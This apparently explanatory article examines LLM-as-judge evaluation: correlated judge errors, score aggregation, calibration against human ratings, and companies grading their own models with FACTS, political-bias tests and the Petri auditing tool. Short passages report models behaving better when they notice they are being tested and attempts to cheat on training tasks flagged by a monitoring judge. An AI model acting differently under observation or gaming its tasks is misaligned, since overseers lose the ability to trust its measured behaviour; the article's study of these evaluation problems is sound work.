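Models often make the same mistakes even when they aren't acting as judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

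The chance figures are somewhat too low a baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. The differences between pairs of models are still informative. Two models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did two accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak judges on a panel with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining errors more likely to be shared.

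Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect scores when a model's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

The problem is especially clear when judges check facts from memory. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) took true statements and changed a number or a name to make them false. Three small judges from different companies decided whether to accept each statement. The study counted only the statements that GPT-4o had recognised as false, to exclude any that were too obscure to check.

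All three judges accepted the same 15.9% of the statements with a false number. If the judges had erred independently at their individual error rates, all three would have accepted about 5%. For false names, the figures were 3.1% and about 0.2%. Sending statements to human review only when judges disagree would miss all of these cases.

Larger judges did not solve the problem. On 190 false scientific claims, the three small judges unanimously accepted 10, and a panel of larger models from the same three families accepted 21. The small judges unanimously accepted none when Zhou and Lin gave them a trusted source for each claim. This result depends on good sources. When a simple search tool chose the passages, the panel accepted few false claims, but only about 30% of the true ones, down from 60%.

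Shu's study of computer programs also suggests that a different kind of evidence can help more than another judge. Running a fifth of the available tests on each program gave the right verdict 87.6% of the time, more often than any judge or the panel. When Shu replaced a randomly chosen judge on the seven-judge panel with the test result, the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, although its number of effective votes did not increase.

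The improvement came entirely from the 16% of programs on which the panel had split four to three, because changing one vote can't alter a five-to-two decision. The number of effective votes is an average over all items, so it may not reflect an improvement that affects only the close ones. A researcher who can check only some items by another method should start with the close votes, but also include a random sample of unanimous ones to look for shared errors.

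### Ways of combining the verdicts

The usual ways of combining scores protect against different problems. In this invented example, an answer deserves 74 points out of 100 but needs 80 to pass.

| Situation | Three scores | Mean | Median | Lowest | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disagreement | 70, 74, 78 | 74 | 74 | 70 | fail |
| One judge broken | 70, 74, 0 | 48 | 70 | 0 | fail |
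| Two judges share an error | 85, 89, 78 | 84 | 85 | 78 | pass |

The mean uses all the judges' scores and works best when their errors are small and random, but one broken judge can move it a long way. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) measured how often this might happen. When a script could not read a judge's reply, it recorded a score of zero. Across 13 judges, this affected an average of 0.6% of replies on one dataset and 3.4% on another, but the smallest judge failed on 33% of one set of multilingual items.

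If a judge is broken on a fraction α of the answers, the average score on a panel of N judges shifts by:

shift = α × (broken score − correct score) / N

If one of three judges gives unreadable replies a third of the time and these are scored as zero, a candidate that deserves 70 loses an average of 0.33 × 70 / 3 = 7.7 points. The ranking does not change if the failures affect all candidates equally, but a candidate may drop several places if they cluster in its answers, perhaps because the judge handles its style badly. Treating unreadable replies as missing prevents this error, but does not help when the judge returns a valid but absurd score.

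**Median.** The median doesn't depend on how extreme an outlying score is, so a single broken judge on a panel of three can do only limited damage. If that judge returns a zero, the median is still pulled down to the lower of the other two scores, which is why it falls from 74 to 70 in the table. The median gives no protection when most of the judges share an error.

Acharya and colleagues recommend a related method, the geometric median, for judges that score several qualities at once. It finds the set of scores with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets. Suppose the correct scores for accuracy and clarity are both 2.5 out of 5, and a broken judge gives 0 and 5. Each score is possible by itself, but the combination is far from the other judges' scores, so the method gives it less influence. When the researchers replaced some scores with random extremes of this kind, the geometric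 median's error was about 19% smaller than the mean's. The largest improvements came in tests with artificial scores far outside the permitted scale, which a simple range check would catch. When the errors were only random noise, the mean did best.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a majority vote is the same as a median. It strengthens whatever most judges tend to do, including their mistakes. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested judges on claims with conflicting evidence. A single judge wrongly picked a side in 84.0% of these cases, and a majority of three did so in 88.7%. On a second dataset, voting made no difference.

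Taking the lowest score, or letting any judge reject an answer, makes sense when judges are too lenient and a wrong approval would have serious consequences. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested a milder rule with 14 judges that rarely recognised invalid outputs, and found that rejecting an output when at least four judges objected was more accurate than a majority vote. When one objection is enough, larger panels reject more good answers. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of good answers and the errors are independent, a panel of three rejects 14% of them and a panel of nine rejects 37%. Scores from panels of different sizes are therefore not comparable. A broken judge that returns zero also decides the result by itself.

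Leaving out the judge from a candidate's own provider removes family preference, but it can also mean that candidates' scores are calculated in different ways. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, takes the median of three judges' scores. If one of the judges comes from the candidate's provider, it drops that judge and takes the mean of the other two scores.

On yes-or-no criteria, using the mean of two judges for some candidates and a majority of three for others can give equally good candidates different scores. Suppose each judge passes each candidate on 80% of the criteria, independently. The mean of two judges is 80%, but a majority of three passes 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%. A candidate with no judge from its own provider would therefore score almost ten points higher just because of how the verdicts are combined. The gain shrinks as the judges' verdicts become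 more alike. Using the mean for every candidate avoids this problem, but not the strictness problem described earlier.

More elaborate methods give reliable judges more weight. *AGORA* (2026) estimates reliability from the pattern of the judges' scores. Across 100 randomly chosen panels, its results matched human ratings better than those of other standard methods, including the plain mean. But a method that uses only the judges' scores can't detect a bias that all the judges share. Kohli weighted judges by their accuracy against the human labels, which raised the result on the main dataset only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

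Like the choice of judges, the choice of method belongs in the plan.

### What agreement supports

If three outside judges from different providers score the same answers and all clearly put A ahead of B, the result is unlikely to come from one judge's quirk. A single judge might have preferred A because it misapplied a criterion or gave unusual weight to bullet points, but the other two would need to have the same quirk to produce the same result.

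The result could still come from a flaw that all three judges share, such as a preference for long answers, the same factual error or a faulty rubric. Adding more judges of the same kind is a poor way to check for such flaws. At a correlation of 0.39, going from three judges to nine triples the cost and adds only half an effective vote. The money is usually better spent on reference answers, tests that a program can run, or human ratings of a sample.

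## Checking the judges against human ratings

An anchor set, a fixed sample of answers with human ratings, can show how often the judges are wrong and in which direction, even when the judges agree. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are bad, and three judges all accept the same 12 of them. If the judges also agree on the other 88 answers, comparing them with one another will not reveal the mistakes. A person who rates a random half of the answers will find about six of the 12 mistakes.

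The ratings must come from people, or the check is circular. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compares judges with reference labels for 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. So for most of the test, the reported agreement is between models, which the paper acknowledges as a real weakness.

### Correcting a pass rate

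When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The human ratings determine which answers count as good. The judge's observed pass rate combines the good answers it accepts with the bad ones it accepts by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

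Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation above.

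In this invented example, candidates A and B each give 60 good answers out of 100. The judge accepts 90% of the good answers from both, but it accepts 30% of A's bad answers and only 10% of B's.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Bad answers accepted | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Observed pass rate | 66% | 58% |
| Corrected with the candidate's own specificity | 60% | 60% |
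| Corrected with the pooled specificity | 65.7% | 54.3% |

The 8-point gap between A and B comes entirely from the judge's errors. For A, the judge's specificity is 0.7, so the corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 60%. For B, the corrected rate is 0.48 / 0.8, which is also 60%.

In the last row, the researcher pools the human ratings for both candidates. The judge accepted 16 of the 80 bad answers, so the pooled specificity is 0.8. Correcting both candidates' scores with that figure widens the false gap from 8 points, the gap without any correction, to 11.4.

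Each candidate needs its own human ratings. Reusing one set for every candidate assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates whoever wrote the answer, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge-invariance. A judge that favours its own provider's models, or repeats its own mistakes when judging, violates this assumption. Error rates can also vary between kinds of item, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that this variation can bias the result. The rated answers should therefore cover the same mix of items as the benchmark.

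The correction also needs a judge that can tell good answers from bad ones. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies small errors. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can separate sound research proposals from weak ones. Llama 3.3 70B recognised 100% of the proposals that experts judged sound, but only 5.4% of those they judged weak. The published figures imply that the experts considered about 26% of the proposals sound, while the model accepted about 96%. With these error rates, a one-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by more than 18 points.

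With a harsher prompt, the model recognized more of the weak proposals (55.6%) but fewer of the sound ones (74.4%). The same one-point change would then move the corrected rate by about 3 points. This is a large improvement, but the model still misjudged many proposals of both kinds.

### How many answers people need to rate

Only bad answers can be used to measure the judge's specificity, and a good candidate produces few of them. A random 100 of A's answers would include about 40 bad ones, so the 95% interval for the judge's specificity would be 70% ± 14 points. If the judge also scores 1,000 other answers, the corrected pass rate is 60% ± 13 points. Averaging the 100 human ratings without using the judge would give ± 9.6 points. The formula gives a wider interval because it uses the human ratings only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the candidate's pass rate directly.

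Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the ratings. It corrects the judge's pass rate on the unrated answers by adding the average difference between the human and judge verdicts (human minus judge) on the rated ones. For example, if the judge passes 66% of the unrated answers, and on 100 rated answers the judge passes 67 and people pass 61, the estimate is 66 − 6 = 60%. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts track the human ones poorly. The refined version's interval in this example is ± 7.7 points.

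Comparing two candidates takes more ratings. With 100 ratings per candidate, the interval for the gap between A and B would be about ± 10 points, too wide to rule out the judge's false 8-point lead. With 400 per candidate, it would be about ± 5.4 points. Both figures are for independent samples. Rating both candidates' answers to the same items usually narrows the interval.

If bad answers are rare, a researcher can deliberately include more of them. *SoSBench* (2025), a safety benchmark, used 1,200 hand-labelled answers to choose a judge. It took 200 from each of six models, half classified as safe by an existing safety classifier and half as unsafe. This gives enough examples of both kinds, but no longer in the benchmark's proportions. Before calculating a pass rate from such a sample, the researcher has to weight each half by the share of all the answers that the classifier put in that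 group.

Correcting a judge's general strictness takes fewer ratings. Sunkavalli calculated how far each essay judge scored above or below the human raters on average, adjusted the judge's scores by that amount, and tested the result on essays not used for the calibration. On the 0-to-1,000 scale, the judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-rated essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The best method also stretched or compressed each judge's scale, and it reduced the error to 154.

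Sunkavalli concludes that calibrating on 30 to 100 essays removes most of the error that calibration can remove. The best method removed 37 points, while simple subtraction removed 29 with 30 essays and 31 with 100. But about 80% of the original error remained even with the best method, because much of it consists of disagreements about particular essays. Calibration reduced the number of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed, but 26% of all essays still ended up on the wrong side of the pass mark.

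Calibration also helps when a provider replaces a judge. Calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 to an expected 0.1 points. A single calibration would usually be accurate to within 13 points.

These figures apply to a single correction per judge, which shifts every candidate's score by the same amount and so cannot change their ranking. To correct the ranking, the researcher has to estimate the judge's error separately for each candidate, so the number of human ratings needed grows with the number of candidates.

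### How much human work a judge can save

A judge that is no more accurate than the candidate can at best halve the number of human ratings needed, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With n human ratings and unlimited judge verdicts:

equivalent number of human ratings = n / (1 − ρ²)

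If a judge agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate's answers are right, ρ² cannot exceed one half. In that case, 100 human ratings plus any number of judge verdicts give an estimate no more precise than 200 human ratings alone would. The proof covers every unbiased method that uses a random sample of human ratings and yes-or-no verdicts from the judge.

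An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a candidate gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge correctly judges 90% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones. The judge rejects nine of the ten bad answers but also nine of the 90 good ones, so only half of the answers it rejects are bad. Here ρ² is 0.39, so adding the judge's ratings makes 100 human ratings as informative as at most 164 human ratings alone.

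In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The proof applies to any substitute for the correct verdict, so the same limit applies to a panel's majority vote if the vote is no more accurate than the model being judged.

A judge can reduce the number of human ratings needed by more when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For instance, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model being evaluated, the maximum reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Giving the judge a reference answer can make checking easier.

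Evaluators still need human ratings of each candidate even when a judge's agreement rate is high. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of each candidate's answers, its errors could all favor one candidate, raising that candidate's score by 10 points and lowering the other's by 10, creating a false gap of 20 points. Even the 97.1% agreement that GPT-5.4 reached with human labels in AGENTABSTAIN would allow a false gap of almost six points between two candidates' measured rates of abstaining.

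A judge can rank two candidates in the wrong order when both are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a researcher uses its answers as the answer key. One candidate answers the same 80 correctly plus five more. It matches the key on those 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95%. A perfect candidate matches the key only on the 80 questions the judge got right, so it scores 80%.

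### Questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a judge's accuracy depends on whether it knows the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of those models then acted as judges and tried to pick the correct answer from pairs in which the experts had marked only one as correct.

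The table shows two judges' agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. It separates the questions each judge had answered correctly as a candidate from those it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
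| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |

Without a reference, both judges did much worse on the questions they had answered incorrectly. Giving GPT-4o its own wrong answer as a reference lowered its agreement further, while a human-written solution restored most of it. Newer models can answer many more questions than these judges from 2024, but the same problem can arise on any benchmark hard enough that the judge gets some questions wrong.

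A reference answer must be correct, but it doesn't have to be written by a person. In a separate comparison of all five judges on questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o solutions that people had confirmed, and 0.69 with human-written solutions. When experts subtly altered a reference to make it wrong, agreement fell to 0.21. Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 solutions supplied with the existing benchmark were wrong or contained invalid reasoning.

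Checking reference solutions is often the best first use of an expert's time. One checked solution improves every judge's scoring of every candidate, while a human rating applies to only one answer. The researcher still needs some human ratings for each candidate, because a judge can misapply a correct reference.

### When experts' opinions are the only reference

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, a task with no solution to check. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

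The models scored between about 41% and 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on other tasks. With only 92 pairs, each model's interval is about ±10 points, so the results are little help in identifying the better judge. They do show that general ability is a poor guide to whether a model can judge this kind of work.

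Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so a preference for one provider's text cannot explain the failures. Baig and colleagues found two other causes. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite an instruction in the rubric not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

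The comparison between models and researchers somewhat favours the researchers, who could discuss and revise their scores while each model judged alone. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, which may be wrong. If someone later runs the proposed experiments, the results are a better reference than researchers' opinions.

### The limits of human ratings

People often disagree about difficult answers. In *No Free Labels*, three experts gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers, even though they had the solutions. The researchers excluded 14% of the answers as too ambiguous. In *TASTE*, researchers agreed on 53% of the pairs before discussion, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only ratings made with strong confidence.

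Dropping the disputed answers gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier, so a judge will probably look more accurate on such an anchor set than it is on the full benchmark. Reporting the judge's accuracy on the disputed answers separately would show how much dropping them matters.

Errors in the human ratings also distort the correction. If raters reverse 10% of the correct verdicts at random, a true gap of ten points between two candidates shrinks to eight. Having several people rate each answer reduces random errors, but not errors the raters share. Large disagreements between raters also make it hard to tell whether a judge needs correcting. On one of the four sets of English essays in Sunkavalli's study, Qwen3 32B's typical error was smaller than the typical difference between the two trained human raters.

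Expert ratings take a lot of time. Each question in the finance benchmark took about an hour to write, clean and check. The schedule for *TASTE* implies about 90 hours of rating and discussion, or roughly one hour per pair in the final benchmark.

Each new candidate adds to the cost because it needs its own human ratings. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions that relies on human evaluators, points out that its organisers will lose access to the original experts over time and that a new group would rate differently. Having the new group re-rate some of the old answers would help the organisers distinguish a difference in strictness from a difference between candidates.

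Comparing judges with human raters won't reveal a bias that both share. For example, Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that judge models favour long answers regardless of quality, and human raters may do the same. Precise instructions to the raters can reduce this risk. The experts in *No Free Labels* had to mark an entire answer wrong if any part of it was wrong, so a longer answer had more chances to be marked wrong.

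## Using a provider's model to check the provider's own products

A company that releases a model usually tests it too, and often uses another of its own models as the judge. The company also makes many other choices that affect the result, so readers put too much weight on the judge when they either dismiss such results outright or accept them once a competitor's model has produced similar scores.

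### Five layers of independence

An evaluation involves training the judge, writing the rubric, choosing the test cases, running the candidate models and deciding what to publish. A provider can give one of these tasks to an outsider and keep the rest, so an evaluation can be independent in some respects and not in others. Re-scoring saved answers with an outside judge changes only who trained the judge. It can't reveal that the rubric rewards exactly what the provider trained its model to do, or that the provider ran its own model with more helpful settings than its competitors' models.

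Google and Anthropic have used their own models as judges in three tests that compare their models with competitors'. Google's FACTS Grounding measures whether answers stick to a source document. Anthropic has a test of political even-handedness and Petri, a tool for detecting misbehaviour in simulated conversations.

| Layer | FACTS Grounding (first version) | Even-handedness (2025) | Petri 2.0 (2026) |
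|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the judges | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Anthropic, with OpenAI for a check on a sample | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Wrote the rubric | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Chose the test cases | Google, using requests from contractors | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Claude and GPT models leading the conversations |
| Ran the candidates | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic |
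| Decided what to publish | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic |

### Google's FACTS

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each model a document and asked it to complete a task, such as writing a summary, using only that document. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The team kept half of the 1,719 items private to protect the leaderboard from manipulation.

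Google's models were among those being tested, so the team used three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team tested seven judging prompts against human labels on 402 answers and picked the best prompt for each judge separately, so that no judge used a prompt refined on another judge.

Jacovi and colleagues found that the judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers. Some of that gap could reflect a real difference in quality, since the answers being compared are different. This table shows the percentage of accurate answers, based on the published scores and averaged over the public and private items.

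| Judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.9 | 87.0 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o | 77.3 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 72.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 77.7 |
| Average | 83.6 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 78.8 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash came first overall and would have done so without Google's judge. It led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 3.2 points with Google's judge and by 7.5 with GPT-4o, whose provider made neither model. Gemini led GPT-4o by 2.0 points with Google's judge and by 7.9 with Anthropic's. The gaps were small with Google's judge partly because it was lenient. It had accepted 56% of the answers that people labelled inaccurate, so its scores cluster near the top.

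The judges also vary around the average of 3.23%. Subtracting each judge's general leniency, as described earlier, leaves an excess for its own answers of about 6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3 for GPT-4o and −1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures are uncertain by a few points, but they show no sign that Google's judge favoured its own answers.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four tests into one factuality score. Google's control of the other parts of the evaluation matters more in this later version. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, runs all the models being tested. The updated Grounding test uses two judges, a Gemini model and GPT-5, so a comparison between Google and OpenAI no longer has an outside judge.

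Gemini 3 Pro came first in the combined ranking with 68.8, against 61.8 for GPT-5, though it was slightly behind GPT-5 on Grounding. About five points of its seven-point lead come from a test of factual questions that the models answer from memory. Without that test, the lead would shrink to 2.5 points, and Claude 4.5 Opus would rise from sixth place to fourth. It's reasonable to measure memory for facts, but Google chose to make it a quarter of the score, and re-scoring the answers with new judges wouldn't show how much that choice affects the ranking.

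### Anthropic's test of political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, mostly about US politics. The prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help for opposing sides, for example a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main judge, reads the two answers from the model being tested and decides whether one is better or both are similarly helpful. The score is the percentage of pairs in which it judges the answers similarly helpful.

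| Candidate | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The judge compares a candidate's two answers with each other, not with a competitor's, so a bonus for familiar text would go to both answers and mostly cancel. The usual objection to an AI grading itself, that judges tend to give their own text extra points, therefore has little force here. The judge also placed two competitors above Claude, although Anthropic treats the top four as about equal.

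A better reason for the objection is that the judge and the candidate may share an idea of balance. Anthropic trains Claude towards traits such as avoiding strong partisan stances. If that training left a slight slant, both the model that wrote a slanted pair of answers and the model that judged them could treat the pair as balanced. A judge from another company only partly tests for this, because it may have learned a similar slant from similar data.

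Anthropic ran such a check, with GPT-5 as the judge on a sample of 250 prompts. The explanatory file in the code repository, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar test. But both judges consider most pairs even-handed, so they would agree about 82% of the time by chance. After the usual correction for chance, their agreement was 0.55 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.76 between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models agreed with each other more often than the human raters did, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate, since they may share errors.

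An overall agreement rate is also a poor guide to any single candidate. If the two judges disagree on 8% of pairs split evenly across six candidates, and all the disagreements concern one candidate, they disagree on 48% of that candidate's pairs. In an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic reports that the two judges' scores differed most for Llama 4. Its staff checked the disagreements by hand and found that GPT-5 had sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and didn't do what the prompt asked, or in which one side got stronger evidence and a clearer structure. Claude had marked these pairs as uneven.

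Claude's verdicts seem closer to the rubric, which asks for similar depth and evidence on both sides. But Anthropic wrote that rubric, and a reader who cares mainly about whether a model takes sides might prefer GPT-5's more lenient grading. Llama's 66% therefore reflects a demanding standard. Neither Claude nor GPT-5 can serve as an outside judge of Claude's lead over GPT-5, but a Gemini judge could have.

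A larger problem with that lead of five or six points is how Anthropic ran the candidates. It gave the Claude models their latest system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), to which it had just added instructions on political even-handedness. It gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt. Anthropic discloses this and acknowledges that system prompts can have an appreciable effect. The scores may fairly describe what users of Claude's app would get, but they can't show whether Claude itself is more even-handed than GPT-5. Re-scoring with other judges could not remove this advantage, because they would be scoring the same answers.

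The result also had commercial value. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) links the test to an executive order by President Trump that required chatbots sold to the US government to be free of political bias. Fortune (2025) described complaints about bias as a business risk for the whole industry. Readers therefore have reason to look closely at the choices that helped Claude against GPT-5. This doesn't mean that Anthropic shaped the test to win, and a company with that aim would be unlikely to have published a ranking with Gemini and Grok on top.

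Anthropic published the prompts and the grading instructions, so others can repeat the test with another judge or different settings. Eleven days after publication, it corrected the share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%, which moved the model from below Grok 4 and Llama 4 to just above them.

Anthropic was still using a Claude model as the judge in September 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Both models come from Anthropic, so a constant preference for Claude cannot explain the improvement. But if the judge shares a bias with both models, it could miss that bias.

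### How OpenAI checks its grader

OpenAI supplied the questions, the judge model and the models being tested in its evaluation of political bias. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the questions on each topic worded from five political positions. GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, scored answers from four OpenAI models, including itself. The two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than the older models.

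OpenAI checked the judge by comparing its scores with reference answers while refining the instructions. It wrote these answers to follow its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The comparison can show that the judge recognises what OpenAI considers objective, but not that people outside the company would agree. OpenAI mentions no check with another provider's judge. Such a check would be particularly useful for the 30% improvement, because the judge was one of the two models that improved, and any extra leniency towards its own answers would make the improvement look larger.

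OpenAI and Anthropic also define bias differently. OpenAI's judge deducts points when an answer amplifies a user's political stance. Anthropic's rubric counts emotional resonance as part of a persuasive argument and requires only that both sides get equally good arguments. A model that writes rousing essays for either side on request could therefore do well on Anthropic's test and badly on OpenAI's. Each company's definition matches what it trains its models to do, which gives those models an advantage on its own test. There is also no neutral definition to use instead. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that even moderate opinions are political positions.

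### Anthropic's Petri

In Petri, a model called the auditor follows a short written scenario, playing the user and simulating software tools. The model being tested responds over many turns, and a judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception or flattery. When Anthropic first released Petri in October 2025, it tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic's announcement didn't name the judge, although such a small lead could easily depend on which model did the scoring.

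Anthropic's next version, *Petri 2.0* (2026), was much more open about this. Each candidate went through 181 scenarios twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored all 362 of the resulting transcripts, giving 1,086 scores per candidate. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 roughly tied for the best results.

The auditor decides what to say next, so a Claude auditor might press some candidates harder than others. No judge can fix this, because the difference would already be in the saved transcripts. With two auditors, a researcher can check whether a candidate does better when its own provider's model asks the questions. When Claude Opus 4.5 is compared with GPT-5.2, only one of the three judges, Gemini 3 Pro, comes from a provider that made neither model. The published averages combine its scores with those of the other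 two judges, so a table with each judge's scores would be more informative here.

Anthropic still wrote the scenarios, and it warns that absolute scores depend on how many of them could provoke a given behaviour, a number that is largely arbitrary. Relative scores can also mislead, because a model may behave better when it notices a test, and recent Claude models often remark that they are being tested, more often than Gemini 3 Pro does. Anthropic reduced these remarks by 47% for the median Claude model by rewriting the scenarios and filtering out implausible messages from the auditor. Using another company's judge would not fix the rest of the problem.

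Anthropic kept the three-provider panel for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the reference page *Petri*, the judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the results were averages over all three.

On May 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was handing Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools (Signal and Syntax, 2026). Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral. The handover changes who maintains the scenarios and the rubric, which adding judges can't do, but users still choose the judge each time they run the tool. The example commands in *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, use Claude models as both auditor and judge, with an OpenAI model as the candidate. Someone who copies them uses a competitor's model to judge OpenAI's, even though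 an independent organisation maintains the software.

### What a provider's own judge is good for

A provider's own judge is most useful for screening, where people can check what it finds. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read a sample of episodes from every training step and flag attempts to cheat on tasks. An outside judge would have needed access to confidential training data from an unreleased model. If the judge wrongly flags an episode, a person who reads it can correct the mistake. A missed attempt is more dangerous because nobody may look at that episode again, so staff should also read a random sample of the episodes the judge didn't flag.

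Findings against the provider's interest also deserve more weight than findings in its favour. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a draft of the alignment section of the system card and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. The model called it "an accurate and unusually candid summary", which is weak evidence coming from an Anthropic model. But it also pointed out that the draft described one incident from external testing and left out two related observations that staff had grouped with it internally. Anthropic confirmed this and explained that it needed outside partners' approval to describe the other two. The criticism is useful because an outside judge couldn't have made it without access to the internal discussions, and because readers can see Anthropic's response.

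This reasoning assumes that the judge favours its own provider, which isn't always true. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main judge in the even-handedness test, chose its own answers less often than expected in the experiment by Yang, Hu and colleagues described earlier. If a judge undervalues models from its own family, a result against its provider is no more trustworthy than any other. The bias can also change between versions. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first Claude model to do so since Opus 4.7.

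A provider's own judge is least useful when the provider's model wins narrowly. In the first Petri release, Sonnet 4.5 finished slightly ahead of GPT-5, so even a small preference for Sonnet 4.5 in the judging could have decided the order.

### Why a competitor's judge has a stake too

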